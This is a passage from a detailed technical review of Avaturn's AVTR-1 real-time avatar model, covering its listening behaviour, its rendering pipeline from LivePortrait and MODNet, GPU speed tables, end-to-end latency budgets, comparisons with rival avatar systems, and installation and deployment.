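Sherman also wrote that the face responds to "your words and your tone". A commenter who had tried the demo, and to whom Sherman had explained the feature, made the stronger claim that the expression changes when the meaning does. The commenter complained that if you tell most avatars "my mom died", they blink, nod and say something like "oh, that's nice to hear". AVTR-1 doesn't control the voice agent that produces the spoken reply, so the claim is only that AVTR-1's face would react better.

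AVTR-1 gets no transcript, and Avaturn's model card lists no camera view of the user and no emotion setting. If the avatar's face responds to what the user means, it can only do so based on the sound of the user's voice.

The avatar may well respond to the user's tone. HuBERT's features keep some information about pitch, loudness and rhythm as well as speech sounds. People usually announce a death slowly and quietly, and the listeners in the training videos probably looked serious when they heard that kind of voice. A network could learn this connection without learning anything about death, though its reaction might look just like understanding to a user who is announcing one.

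The avatar could be responding to the words themselves, since developers have built speech recognition systems on HuBERT, which shows that its features contain enough information to recover the words. The motion generator would still have to learn which words call for which expression, and its training data is small for that. At 150 words a minute, 926 hours of conversation contain about eight million words, while large language models train on trillions. The generator may well have learned a few common cues, such as laughter or "oh no", but it is unlikely to have learned much about what sentences mean.

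The generator is also limited by its memory, since it receives only three seconds of past audio, or seven to eight words. If the user says "She didn't make it", the right expression depends on whether the story was about an operation or a missed train, but by then the story is no longer in the generator's input. Some of the story's mood may survive indirectly, because the generator also receives the avatar's recent movements, and a face that has turned serious may stay serious for a while.

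It would be fairly easy to test whether the meaning of the user's words affects the avatar's reactions. One could record "my sister just got the job" and "my sister just lost the job" with the same pitch, loudness and timing, then play each to the avatar many times, since the random starting noise makes every run different. If the avatar's face differed reliably between the two sentences over many such pairs, the words would be having an effect. A second test would keep the words and change the tone. A third would filter the speech until the words are unintelligible but the melody remains. If the avatar reacted to that as it does to normal speech, it would be responding to the melody. Avaturn hasn't published such a test, but anyone with a suitable graphics card could run one because the weights are open.

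Kravtsov and colleagues found that the user's speech helps to predict the avatar's movements, even after accounting for the avatar's earlier behaviour and the user's own motion. The same was true of real listeners and two rival two-track systems, but they found no such effect for four generators that don't receive the user's voice. So AVTR-1's listening face seems to be more than a generated idle loop. But the speech features in the test combine words and intonation, so the result can't distinguish a response to meaning from a response to tone.

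### Adding a camera or a language model

AVTR-1 cannot react to a user who smiles silently. Avatar Forcing, a system by Ki and colleagues, addresses this by using video of the user's facial movements as well as the voices of the user and the avatar. In their examples, the avatar smiles shortly after the user does, while a version without the video input stays still as long as the user is silent.

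In Ki and colleagues' results, the video input alone appears to account for only a small part of the improvement. They measured how closely the avatar's movements correlate with the user's, then compared that correlation with the one between the two real people in the recording. A difference of zero would be a perfect match.

| Version | Expression gap | Head pose gap |
|---|---|---|
| User's voice only | 0.052 | 0.175 |
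| Voice and facial movements | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| Voice, facial movements and preference training | 0.003 | 0.036 |

Adding the user's face narrowed the gaps by less than a fifth. Most of the remaining improvement came from preference training, a second round in which the network learns from pairs of better and worse examples. The better example was the real listener's movement, and the worse one came from a model that received only the avatar's own voice, so it had nothing to react to. This trains the network away from unresponsive listening without human labels.

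Ki and colleagues didn't try preference training on the version without video, so it isn't clear how much an audio-only system would gain from it. The question is relevant to AVTR-1 because the method could in principle work with two voices alone.

In the Avatar Forcing paper, 42 people compared the system with the paper's own reproduction of INFP on 12 sets of videos, and more than 80% of the overall preferences went to Avatar Forcing. This is better evidence than any of the automatic scores, because the goal is a listener that people find convincing. But the two systems differ in their inputs, training and architecture, so we can't tell from the study how much the camera helped.

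*MindFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast network that turns both voices into facial movement with a slower language model that takes audio directly. Every 1.5 seconds, the language model receives the latest piece of the conversation, the earlier audio and its own earlier answers, and picks one of eight labels for the avatar's emotional state, such as "happy", "sad" or "surprised". It is instructed to infer a listener's emotion from what the other person is saying and to avoid "neutral" when there is any emotional cue. The fast network then uses the label to adjust the face.

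A system like this could distinguish the operation from the missed train, because the whole story is still in the language model's input. But the language model needs 1.38 seconds to process each piece, so the label reaches the face between 1.4 and 2.9 seconds after the word that prompted it. Until then, the fast network reacts to the sound alone. The full system needs 59 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than the consumer cards that can run AVTR-1 have. It also outputs movements for a 3D character, not video of a photographed face.

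The measured benefit is small so far. Chen and colleagues tested the listening face with different sources for the emotion label. Expression distance fell from 15.21 with random labels to 14.15 with one correct label held fixed, and to 13.86 with the language model's changing labels. Head movement scored the same in all three cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting the general mood right, and following its changes reduced the distance by only about 2% more. However, this kind of average may miss the moments that matter most, because a single smile at bad news would barely change it but the user would notice. MindFlow also did best in a blind comparison of naturalness and fit, but that comparison included only 24 evaluations.

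The voice agent behind AVTR-1 already interprets the user's words, but it can't pass on an emotion because AVTR-1 has no input for one. The agent can influence the face only through the sound of its own speech, and it is normally silent while the user is talking. A developer can raise the guidance weight on the listening track, which should make the reactions stronger, but can't use it to choose between a smile and a frown.

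## How one photo becomes moving video

The motion generator produces only 42 numbers per frame, whether the avatar is talking or listening. The renderer has to turn those numbers into a picture of a particular person, using a single photo as the only guide to that person's appearance.

The networks that draw the face come from LivePortrait (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a system that makes a portrait copy the movements of a person in a video. It measures the movement in each video frame and applies it to the portrait. AVTR-1 applies generated movement instead of movement from a video. Guo and colleagues had tried something similar, using a network that predicted the movement from speech.

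### Preparing the photo

The software prepares the photo once, at the start of a session. A face detector and two landmark models locate the face, and the software crops the photo around it. LivePortrait's networks use a 256-by-256-pixel crop, so a very high-resolution photo adds little to the face itself.

Two networks then process the crop. The appearance extractor converts it into a feature volume, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that describes what the person looks like. The motion extractor estimates the head's angle, size and position, the facial expression, and where 21 keypoints would be if the face looked straight ahead with a neutral expression. The software keeps the results in memory, and neither network runs again during the conversation.

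These networks have to learn to separate appearance from movement without labels for either. Chen and Liu trained the corresponding part of DyStream to reproduce a video frame, using the motion from that frame and the appearance from a separate image. The motion numbers can hold little detail about skin texture or hairstyle, so the networks learn to take those from the image. LivePortrait's training data contained 69 million video frames of about 18,900 people. Guo and colleagues also added 60,000 stylised portraits, such as anime faces, as one-frame videos, because a model trained only on real people did poorly on drawings.

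The model learns the keypoints during this training, so they don't necessarily sit on features a person would pick, such as the corner of the mouth. In face vid2vid, the older system that LivePortrait builds on, the eyes always pointed the same way as the head. Guo and colleagues addressed this by tying some of the keypoints to ten ordinary landmarks on the eyes and lips. On one test set, LivePortrait's average gaze error was 7.1 degrees, compared with 10.8 for face vid2vid, though other improvements may have contributed.

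### Moving 21 points

LivePortrait calculates the position of the keypoints with this formula:

x = s (x_c R + δ) + t

- x_c is the set of canonical keypoints, the 21 points on the neutral, forward-facing head. Each has three coordinates.
- R is the rotation of the head.
- δ is the expression, a shift in three dimensions for each point, which makes 63 numbers.
- s is the scale, or how large the head is in the crop.
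- t is the translation, or where the head is in the crop.
- x is the resulting set of positions.

The renderer applies the formula once with the photo's values to get the starting positions, and once per frame with the generated values to get the target positions. AVTR-1 generates the rotation and 39 of the 63 expression numbers. All other values stay as they were in the photo.

As an example, take a point on the lower lip with the made-up coordinates (0, −0.2, 0.3): in the middle of the face, a little below the centre of the head, and towards the viewer. Suppose the photo shows a neutral face looking straight ahead, with s = 1.5 and t = (0.1, 0, 0). The starting position is:

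1.5 × (0, −0.2, 0.3) + (0.1, 0, 0) = (0.1, −0.3, 0.45)

Now the head turns by 10° and the lip drops by 0.02. The turn gives the point a sideways position of 0.3 × sin 10° = 0.052 and a depth of 0.3 × cos 10° = 0.295. Adding the drop of the lip gives (0.052, −0.22, 0.295), so the target position is:

1.5 × (0.052, −0.22, 0.295) + (0.1, 0, 0) = (0.178, −0.33, 0.443)

The point has moved 0.078 sideways and 0.03 down. A point on the side of the head, at (0.5, 0, 0), would move only 0.011 sideways in the same turn. The lips move about seven times as far sideways as the ear, so the head appears to turn instead of sliding across the picture.

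The formula adds the expression after it rotates the head. Guo and colleagues chose this order because the reverse made textures flicker when one person's movements drove another person's face. But with this order, the same expression has different numbers at different head angles. If someone pushes their lips forward by 0.02, the shift is (0, 0, 0.02) when they face the viewer, but (0.01, 0, 0.017) when they have turned by 30°. Kravtsov and colleagues converted all expressions to the head's own coordinates before training. In those coordinates, the pout is always (0, 0, 0.02), so the motion generator doesn't have to learn how the head's angle changes it.

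### Drawing the frame

The renderer adjusts the target keypoints before drawing anything, so that the finished face fits the rest of the photo. The crop includes some of the neck and shoulders, which could otherwise shift out of line with the body outside the crop. The stitching network takes both sets of keypoints, 126 numbers in all, and calculates a correction to the target set. It has only about 45,000 parameters and takes almost no time to run. Guo and colleagues trained it after the other networks, using movements from different people and penalizing any change in the shoulder area. In their examples without stitching, the shoulders are visibly out of line.

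The warp network compares the starting and target keypoints to work out which part of the stored feature volume belongs at each position in the new frame. The renderer then looks up those features and moves them into place. TensorRT, the Nvidia software that runs AVTR-1's networks, has no built-in version of this three-dimensional lookup, so the developer of the outside build on Hugging Face had to compile one for Windows.

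Next, the decoder generates a 512 by 512 pixel image from the moved features. It sometimes has to add things that the photo doesn't show. If the person's mouth is closed in the photo, for example, the decoder has to fill in the teeth from what it learned in training. Guo and colleagues note that it also generates a tongue when the lips open wide.

The software then pastes the painted face back into the full photo, using a stored mask that determines where the new face replaces the old one.

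The last network, MODNet, lets the developer put a different background behind the person. It estimates an alpha matte, which gives the share of each pixel that belongs to the person. Ke, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *MODNet*, use the standard formula for this:

I = αF + (1 − α)B

I is the pixel's colour in the picture, F is the person's colour, B is the background's colour and α is the share of the pixel that the person covers. If dark hair with a brightness of 50 covers 60% of a pixel and the new background has a brightness of 250, the pixel's brightness should be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 250 = 130.

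MODNet makes a rough, low-resolution outline of the person, works out the fine detail along the edge separately, and combines the two. It took 14.9 milliseconds per picture on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. It estimates only each pixel's opacity, α, and not its foreground color, F. If AVTR-1's software uses the rendered pixel as F, some of the old background will remain in the hair, and a portrait taken against a white wall may have a pale fringe when placed in front of a dark background.

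### What Ditto contributed

LivePortrait's developers didn't release their networks in ONNX, a file format that lets different programs run the same network. Ditto's developers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, converted them, so AVTR-1 uses Ditto's copies.

*Ditto* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also used much the same design as AVTR-1, about 18 months earlier. It generates LivePortrait's motion numbers from speech with a diffusion model, then uses LivePortrait to draw the result. It uses 265 numbers per frame, mostly because it describes the head's angles with a large set of bins instead of three numbers. The only audio it takes is the avatar's own voice, so it can't react to the user. Unlike AVTR-1, it lets a developer set an emotion and control the gaze.

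Li and colleagues changed the 63 expression numbers one at a time to see what each did. Most affected a fairly distinct part of the face. For example, one opens and closes the right eye, and another opens the mouth. This helps explain how AVTR-1 can generate only the 39 numbers for the brow, eyes and mouth.

They also found that LivePortrait doesn't completely separate movement from identity, so the right numbers for a closed eye or an open mouth depend partly on whose face it is. When they stopped giving their motion generator the portrait's canonical keypoints, Sync-C fell from 8.1 to 6.9. AVTR-1's motion generator also receives these keypoints as part of its description of the portrait.

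The most worrying result for AVTR-1 comes from Ditto's user study, in which ten people compared pairs of clips from four systems. Ditto won 84% of its comparisons on visual quality and 81% on lip-sync, but only 49% on the naturalness of expressions and head movements. EchoMimic and Hallo2, which generate the whole picture by diffusion, each won about 59% on naturalness. Li and colleagues think Ditto's motion representation loses some fast, fine movement. The study was small, with five pairs of portraits and recordings, but AVTR-1 may well have the same problem because it represents motion with a subset of the same numbers.

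### Why this is cheap

AVTR-1's motion generator works with a short list of numbers rather than with images. It can therefore refine its output in several steps with little computation, and the networks that draw the face need to run only once per frame.

Drawing the frames still takes much of the time. On an A100, a data-centre card, Ditto took 23 milliseconds to process a piece of audio, 62 to generate 200 milliseconds of movement and 15 to draw each frame, or 75 for five frames. It needed 0.64 seconds to produce one second of video, while three alternatives at the time, EchoMimic, Hallo and Hallo2, needed between 36 and 57 seconds on the same hardware. A larger full picture adds little time, because the networks still draw only the head. When Li and colleagues pasted the head into a picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the time rose by only about 2%.

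Video diffusion models have become much faster since then, but they still need a lot of hardware to run live. Live Avatar ran at 20 frames a second on five H800 data-centre cards at its release in December 2025. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues raised this to the current 45 with lower-precision arithmetic and other software improvements. They report that the system is now 189 times as fast as the version they started from, which implies that the original took about four seconds per frame. Four of the cards do the refinement, and the fifth converts between compressed video and pixels. Each card needs 80 gigabytes of memory, or 48 with a slight loss of quality.

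AVTR-1's warp, decoder, stitching and matting networks add roughly 110 million parameters, judging by the file sizes in the third-party build. With these included, AVTR-1 is about a twenty-fifth the size of Live Avatar.

Smaller diffusion models narrow the gap. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (2025) has 1.3 billion parameters and generates 16 frames a second on a single card, which is fast enough to play its own video in real time but slower than AVTR-1's 25. *TaoMate*, by Gan, Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that generates both sound and picture. Its interactive demo needs four cards, and the team tested it on cards with 72 gigabytes of memory.

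The extra computing lets everything in the picture move. But these models continue from their own earlier pictures, so drift can affect the person's appearance as well as the movement. Huang and colleagues report that in existing systems the person's identity and colours change within minutes. They reduce this drift by adding noise to the stored history, so that the model can follow the movement but not the small faults, and report stable video for more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. AVTR-1 draws every frame from the same stored features of the photo, so errors in skin colour can't build up from frame to frame, although head pose and expression can still drift.

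Guo and colleagues found other inconsistencies in the diffusion systems they tested in 2024. In one video a statue in the background disappeared partway through, and in another the pattern on the person's clothes kept changing. These systems are now old, but a model that regenerates the background still has to keep it consistent. AVTR-1 can avoid this problem by reusing the background.

### Is every pixel of the face generated?

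Sherman's claim that AVTR-1 generates every pixel of the face is accurate for the painted area. The decoder produces that area from scratch for each frame, with four times as many pixels as the crop it works from, so it can't just be copying the crop's pixels.

Those pixels still depend heavily on one photo. Skin, hair and make-up come from the stored features, and the decoder fills in anything the photo doesn't show, so the teeth it draws may look convincing without resembling the person's own. The renderer also has no input for the lighting in the room, so it has to estimate how the shadows should change as the head turns.

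Relying on the photo helps the avatar keep looking like the same person. In Kravtsov and colleagues' tests of seven systems, Ditto and AVTR-1, which draw with the same networks, had the highest face-similarity scores, at 0.95 and 0.94 (1 is a perfect match). High similarity isn't unique to warping, since a diffusion system called SoulX Pro came third at 0.93. DyStream, which also warps a photo but uses different networks, scored 0.87.

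The claim doesn't cover the area outside the face, which is most of the picture. A crop of 512 by 512 pixels would cover about an eighth of a full-HD picture, and the mask may use only part of that crop. The rest of the picture stays still, so the avatar's chest doesn't rise and fall with breathing, and its clothes don't crease when it turns its head.

### Where the picture breaks down

Avaturn's model card says that AVTR-1 is for portraits taken from nearly straight ahead and that unusual poses, covered faces and extreme head angles can reduce quality. It also warns of worse matting for some combinations of lighting and skin tone. It doesn't say how often these problems occur.

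The warning about head angles matches Guo and colleagues' finding that LivePortrait struggles with large differences in pose when the movement comes from another person. If the photo shows the head half turned away, one cheek is barely visible, and the decoder has to make up most of it when the avatar faces forward. AVTR-1 probably won't turn a forward-facing head very far on its own, so the choice of photo matters more than how the avatar moves during the call. The people in its training videos faced the camera or sat at a slight angle, and the limit on the starting noise also suppresses extreme rotations.

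Covered faces cause problems because the appearance extractor stores everything in the crop. If the person is resting their chin on a hand, the feature volume includes the hand, and the warp may stretch it when the jaw moves. A hand outside the crop stays still.

Avaturn doesn't mention glasses or jewellery, but the design suggests they are likely to cause problems. The renderer moves glasses as part of the face, so rigid frames could appear to bend when the eyebrows rise. An earring near the edge of the mask could be partly in the moving picture and partly in the still photo. Developers can check quickly by trying a few portraits.

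Eye contact is another possible weakness. Li and colleagues found that the gaze of Ditto's avatars wandered as the head moved. They corrected it with measurements from a video of an actor who looked at the camera while turning their head. AVTR-1 generates the eye movements itself, and Kravtsov and colleagues don't describe a similar correction or report how well the avatar keeps looking at the user.

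Ke and colleagues report that MODNet, a matting model, can fail on strong motion blur and make mistakes with difficult poses or costumes. Because it processes each frame separately, the edge of the person can also flicker. They suggest comparing each frame with the ones before and after it and smoothing out any sudden change. This means waiting for one more frame, which would add 40 milliseconds at AVTR-1's frame rate. Kravtsov and colleagues don't mention using this smoothing.

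The uneven matting probably comes mainly from MODNet, a third-party network, although the model card attributes it to the online videos that Avaturn used for training. Ke and colleagues trained MODNet mainly on about 3,000 annotated portraits from Flickr. If few of those portraits show people with dark skin in dim light, for example, MODNet may have trouble finding the edge of their hair or face. Neither Ke and colleagues nor Avaturn reports errors by skin tone or lighting, so a company that plans to replace the background should test MODNet on varied portraits. Keeping the photo's own background should hide most matting errors, because the pixels on both sides of the edge then come from the same picture.

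## Speed, delay and the hardware needed

A live avatar has to generate video as fast as it plays and also respond quickly, and some systems do only one of these well. Live Avatar, for example, generates video faster than it plays but takes more than a second to produce the first frame. AVTR-1's throughput, the amount of video it generates per second, depends on the graphics card. Its delay is the time between a sound reaching the system and the matching picture reaching the user. Most of that time is spent waiting for audio, so a faster card hardly reduces it.

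### Which graphics cards keep up

To run AVTR-1 live, a card has to generate each 200-millisecond chunk in 200 milliseconds or less. The real-time factor expresses this as a ratio:

real-time factor = 200 ms / time to generate one chunk

A GPU with a factor of 1.0 or more keeps up with real time. Avaturn's model card lists chunk times for seven Nvidia GPUs, and Kravtsov and colleagues give newer times in their technical report. The last two columns use the model card's times.

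| Graphics card | Model card | Technical report | Real-time factor | Time to generate one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40 | 84 ms | 71 ms (L40S) | 2.4 | 25.2 s |
| A100 | 91 ms | 91 ms | 2.2 | 27.3 s |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 166 ms | 162 ms | 1.2 | 49.8 s |
| RTX 3070 | 181 ms | 180 ms | 1.1 | 54.3 s |
| L4 | 202 ms | 202 ms | 0.99 | 60.6 s |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 206 ms | 207 ms | 0.97 | 61.8 s |
| RTX 4060 | 232 ms | 232 ms | 0.86 | 69.6 s |

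The L40, L40S, A100 and L4 are data-centre cards, and the rest are consumer cards. The L40S is a faster version of the L40, which explains the difference in the first row.

The RTX 4060 is too slow for real-time use because it takes 232 milliseconds to generate each 200-millisecond chunk, or 69.6 seconds for a minute of video. Avaturn Streamer never skips frames or speeds up playback to catch up, so the user would notice short pauses in both picture and voice, and a ten-second answer would take 11.6 seconds to play. The problem could be worse while the avatar is listening, because the user's microphone audio keeps arriving at normal speed and nothing in Kravtsov and colleagues' scheduling rules discards the excess. If the software queues it, the avatar's reactions would be more than eight seconds late after a minute of conversation.

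The L4 and RTX 3060 Ti narrowly miss the limit, so a small software improvement might bring them within it. The RTX 3070 meets it with only about 20 milliseconds to spare per chunk, so running a speech model or a game on the same card would probably make the avatar stutter.

The model card also has a note that its performance figures come from an A100 and that consumer cards will be slower. This can't be true of the whole table, because one card wouldn't produce seven such different times. The note may date from a version that listed only the A100. Kravtsov and colleagues report very similar figures, which they describe as measurements across several cards. These are offline measurements of a single chunk, though, and no outside developer has published timings to compare them with.

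On Product Hunt, a commenter asked whether AVTR-1 runs in real time on a single RTX 4090 or only on data-centre hardware. Avaturn replied that a "decent gaming GPU" is enough. The 4090 isn't in either table, but it is much faster than the 4060 Ti from the same generation, so it should keep up easily. The ordinary 4060 is too slow to run the model in real time.

### The claim of under 200 milliseconds

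In his launch post on Product Hunt, Sherman promised "Sub-200ms end-to-end on one A100 or 4060". The A100 generates a chunk well within that time, but the 4060 doesn't. He may have meant the 4060 Ti, which does.

A bigger problem is that "end-to-end", for a conversation, normally means the whole wait from the end of the user's sentence to the start of the reply. Avaturn's team told a commenter who asked about this that generation takes 80 to 90 milliseconds, but that the delay on the model's side is about 300 because the software has to wait for the lookahead audio. The team said the 300 milliseconds don't include the voice agent or the network. So the 200-millisecond claim can only refer to generating the video.

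Kravtsov and colleagues later worked out the delay from the software's scheduling rules. Suppose the voice agent starts a reply with a piece of speech 120 milliseconds long:

1. The piece arrives 80 milliseconds before the software prepares its next chunk, so it waits for 80 milliseconds.
2. The software puts the piece into the lookahead. There is room for 200 milliseconds of new audio, so the software adds 80 milliseconds of silence in front. Another 5 milliseconds of silence are already there from the previous pass.
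3. After 200 milliseconds, this audio becomes the current chunk, and AVTR-1 generates the frames for it.
4. The software starts this work 100 milliseconds before the frames are due to play, so that the first one is ready in time.

The total is 80 + 85 + 200 + 100 = 465 milliseconds. Putting the silence after the speech instead would create a pause in the middle of the reply's first words, and waiting for a full 200 milliseconds of speech would usually take longer.

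The delay can range from 305 milliseconds, when the piece arrives just in time and fills the available space, to just under 705. Avaturn's figure of 300 is therefore close to the minimum. Kravtsov and colleagues measured somewhat longer delays with two commercial voice agents. The table gives the average over ten replies from each, in milliseconds.

| Cause of delay | OpenAI Realtime API | Cartesia Line | Possible range |
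|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next chunk | 86 | 110 | 0–200 |
| Silence before the speech | 5 | 45 | 5–205 |
| Lookahead | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Head start for drawing | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 390 | 454 | 305–705 |

Cartesia's delay is longer partly because it sends speech in smaller pieces, so the software has more space to fill with silence. The difference in waiting time could easily be due to chance, since the wait depends on when each reply arrives.

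The head start is the only part of the delay that depends on the graphics card. It has to cover the time to the first frame, which is 54 milliseconds on an A100. The other four frames follow at intervals of about 9 milliseconds. A developer with an A100 could shorten the head start to perhaps 60 milliseconds, but this would cut the total delay by only a tenth.

On an RTX 4060 Ti, the first frame takes 99 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. Small variations could make the frame late, even though the card is fast enough on average. Avaturn's developers set the head start to suit their own hardware, so a longer one would probably suit a 4060 Ti better, though replies would be slightly slower.

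Interruptions have a similar delay. The avatar keeps speaking for 305 to 505 milliseconds after the voice agent detects the user talking over it, because the software plays the audio it has already committed to a chunk. The delay averaged 363 milliseconds with OpenAI and 393 with Cartesia. The software also reports how much of the reply it had committed, so that the agent can delete the unheard part from its record of the conversation. Otherwise the agent might respond as if the user had heard it.

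### From the user's last word to the reply

Kravtsov and colleagues estimated the full wait by combining their Cartesia measurement with typical figures from a guide to voice agents by Kwindla Hultman Kramer and the community around Pipecat, an open framework for building such agents.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| User's microphone to Avaturn Streamer | 114 ms |
| Detecting the end of the user's turn and transcribing it | 300 ms |
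| Language model starts its answer | 650 ms |
| Collecting the first sentence | 20 ms |
| Speech synthesis starts | 120 ms |
| Network between Avaturn Streamer and the voice agent, both ways | 10 ms |
| Avaturn Streamer and AVTR-1 | 454 ms |
| Avaturn Streamer to the user's speakers | 89 ms |
| **Total** | **1,757 ms** |

The voice agent accounts for nearly two thirds of this delay, and the avatar for about a quarter. The network between the user and Avaturn Streamer adds only 12 milliseconds in each direction. That requires a nearby server, so a user on another continent would wait longer. Most of the remaining transport time goes to the microphone, audio compression and a buffer that smooths out uneven delivery.

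The guide recommends a target of 1,500 milliseconds. The same system would take 1,293 milliseconds without the avatar, but adding AVTR-1 pushes it past the target. To meet it, a developer would have to cut about 260 milliseconds, mostly from the voice agent.

Faster components would reduce AVTR-1's total delay to between 1.4 and 1.7 seconds, based on figures from *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on voice agents in healthcare. The paper gives 150 to 300 milliseconds for detecting the end of a turn and transcribing it, and 100 to 200 milliseconds for speech synthesis. It recommends a language model that typically starts answering within 500 milliseconds.

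Faster speech recognition can be less accurate, however. Daily, a voice and video infrastructure company, compared speech recognition services in *Benchmarking STT for Voice Agents*. Deepgram's Nova 3 had a typical delay of 247 milliseconds and got 1.62% of words wrong, while Speechmatics took 495 milliseconds and got 1.07% wrong. Choosing Speechmatics would add about a quarter of a second of delay, more than half of what AVTR-1 and its streaming software add.

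### How other avatars compare

Other companies' measurements suggest that Avaturn's budget is realistic. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that animates a character with a video diffusion model of about 57 billion parameters. Over seven weeks of real use, a typical reply took 2.1 seconds, of which the avatar system accounted for 0.49. In April 2026, LemonSlice, another avatar company, reported that its Flash model takes an average of 0.47 seconds to respond after it receives the first speech, and that the whole reply takes 2.04 seconds.

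AVTR-1 is much smaller than Runway's model, but its delay of 0.39 to 0.45 seconds is only slightly shorter because its software still has to wait for audio. The smaller size mainly saves money on hardware, since AVTR-1 can run on one gaming card while Runway's model needs four H100 data-centre cards for each conversation. Runway's model draws the whole picture at a higher resolution than AVTR-1 draws the face, and it can animate cartoon and fantasy characters.

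LemonSlice's test was also easier than a normal conversation. The agent only had to answer a recorded "hello" with a random number, so the language model had very little to do. The company says that longer instructions could slow the reply, but also that running the voice agent locally probably added some delay.

*Avatar latency benchmark*, by Anam, another avatar company, used real conversations with 60 people to measure the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply. In one of its two studies, each company used its own full system. In the other, they all used the same speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis.

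| Avatar | Company's own system | Shared voice system |
|---|---|---|
| Anam | 1.24 s | 2.12 s |
| Synthesia | not tested | 2.20 s |
| Tavus | 1.86 s | 2.46 s |
| HeyGen | 1.82 s | 2.58 s |
| LemonSlice | 2.10 s | 2.70 s |

Changing the voice system slowed Anam's typical reply by 0.88 seconds, while changing the avatar on the shared system made a difference of at most 0.58 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies' setups differed in other ways too, but it supports Avaturn's conclusion that the voice agent is the best place to save time. Typical times also don't show the long waits on the shared system, where more than a third of replies took over three seconds.

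All these figures come from companies that sell avatars, and each company tends to do well in its own tests. LemonSlice beat Anam in LemonSlice's test but came last in both of Anam's. The companies tested different versions. Anam used LemonSlice's default settings in October, before LemonSlice made Flash the default in November, so Anam may have tested a slower model. Anam acknowledges its conflict of interest and has published its code and data. Neither company tested AVTR-1.

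*VideoFDB*, a paper by Mazumdar, Park and colleagues at Nvidia and David AI, provides measurements from outside these companies. The researchers connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Native to two avatar generators and found that the replies came 2.8 to 3.5 seconds later than those of real people in the same situations. A reply after 1.8 seconds may be competitive for an avatar, but people in ordinary conversation leave an average gap of only about 0.2 seconds, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

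Advertised response times are often much shorter than full reply times because they cover only one stage. LemonSlice's *Best Real-Time Avatars in 2026* (2026) lists 180 milliseconds for Anam, under 250 for Beyond Presence and under 300 for LiveAvatar. Even in Anam's own benchmark, its full replies took about seven times as long as its advertised figure. Sherman's 200 milliseconds also covers only one stage.

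### "9X faster"

When Avaturn launched its hosted service in November 2025, it claimed its model was "9X Faster" but didn't say in its Product Hunt launch post what it was faster than. When a commenter asked in May 2026, the team replied that the comparison was with an offline generator, which doesn't run in real time, and called it "more 'real-time vs not' than a clean like-for-like baseline".

The claim therefore doesn't mean that Avaturn's avatars reply nine times as fast as a competitor's. It also predates AVTR-1 by six months. Avaturn hasn't named the generator it compared against, and the speedup depends heavily on that choice. Ditto was more than fifty times as fast as three offline diffusion systems, so a ninefold advantage over an unnamed offline system isn't remarkable.

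### Installing AVTR-1

AVTR-1 needs an Nvidia card from the Ampere generation, which appeared in 2020, or a later one. It also needs version 12 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its cards, and version 10 of TensorRT. The installation has four main steps:

1. The developer copies the code from GitHub and installs the supporting software.
2. A script downloads the model weights, sample portraits and backgrounds.
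3. Another script uses TensorRT to compile the networks for the developer's card.
4. A third script starts a local video stream.

The compiled networks, called engines, are fast because TensorRT chooses the best way to run each calculation on a particular type of card, but an engine usually works only on the generation of cards it was built for. The third-party build on Hugging Face lets owners of RTX 40-series cards skip the compilation. Its developer made the engines on a 4060 Ti, and they won't load on 30-series or 50-series cards, whose owners have to compile their own.

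The files in this build total about 1.1 gigabytes. Running the model takes more memory than that, but the small size suggests that speed is a bigger obstacle than memory on most recent gaming cards.

The grid-sampling plugin is the most awkward component. It adds the three-dimensional lookup that TensorRT lacks. Without it, TensorRT can't compile the network that warps the face, and the installation fails.

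Avaturn supplies the plugin only for Linux. The third-party build includes a Windows version, which its developer compiled with Nvidia's and Microsoft's programming tools for several generations of cards up to the 40 series. It can therefore be useful even to someone who has to recompile the engines, though owners of 50-series cards may need to recompile the plugin too.

AVTR-1 can install successfully on a card that is too slow for smooth video. For example, the scripts will compile it for an RTX 4060, and the developer may not discover the problem until a conversation is under way.

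### Avaturn Streamer and larger deployments

Avaturn Streamer has its own licence and three main parts. The first exchanges sound and video with the user's browser through WebRTC, the usual technology for web video calls. The second connects to the voice agent, and the third cuts both voices into chunks and requests frames from AVTR-1. The parts communicate through a shared message system, so a developer can replace the voice agent or the video connection without rewriting the rest.

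Avaturn promised examples for Cartesia and Pipecat in its launch post. The code repository has connectors for Cartesia and OpenAI. According to Product Hunt's *Products used by Avaturn Live*, the repository also has a Pipecat example, and Avaturn uses Pipecat to run its hosted service.

A new voice agent has to meet two conditions to work well with Avaturn Streamer:

- It should mark where each stretch of speech starts and ends. If it sends continuous audio without these marks, the software treats the whole call as one long utterance, and the 705-millisecond limit no longer applies.
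- It has to send speech at least as fast as the speech plays. If a piece is late, the software pauses the picture and sound until it arrives.

Sherman also said that developers can use Avaturn Streamer with any other open-weights video model that runs in real time. This may take some work, because the software prepares audio in the exact lengths that AVTR-1 needs. Kravtsov and colleagues tested the software only with their own model.

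Serving many users requires more than the released code. Avaturn's team told a developer on Product Hunt that it would also require software to start and stop streams, which Avaturn planned to release later, and a group of graphics cards with some spare capacity.

AVTR-1 itself should be fairly easy to share between users, because it carries only 0.64 megabytes of information per conversation from one chunk to the next. An A100 could in theory alternate between two conversations, using 182 of every 200 milliseconds, but one slow chunk would disturb both. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report a test with several users on one card.

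Spare capacity matters because users won't wait long for a face to appear. In Anam's tests of complete systems, the typical time from pressing "start" to the first picture ranged from 1.4 seconds for Anam to 9.7 seconds for LemonSlice. Runway's software takes about six and a half minutes to start on a new set of cards, mostly to compile and warm up the model, so the company keeps spare sets running. AVTR-1 can load engines that a developer compiled earlier, so it should start faster, but Avaturn hasn't published a start-up time.

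## What supports the state-of-the-art claim

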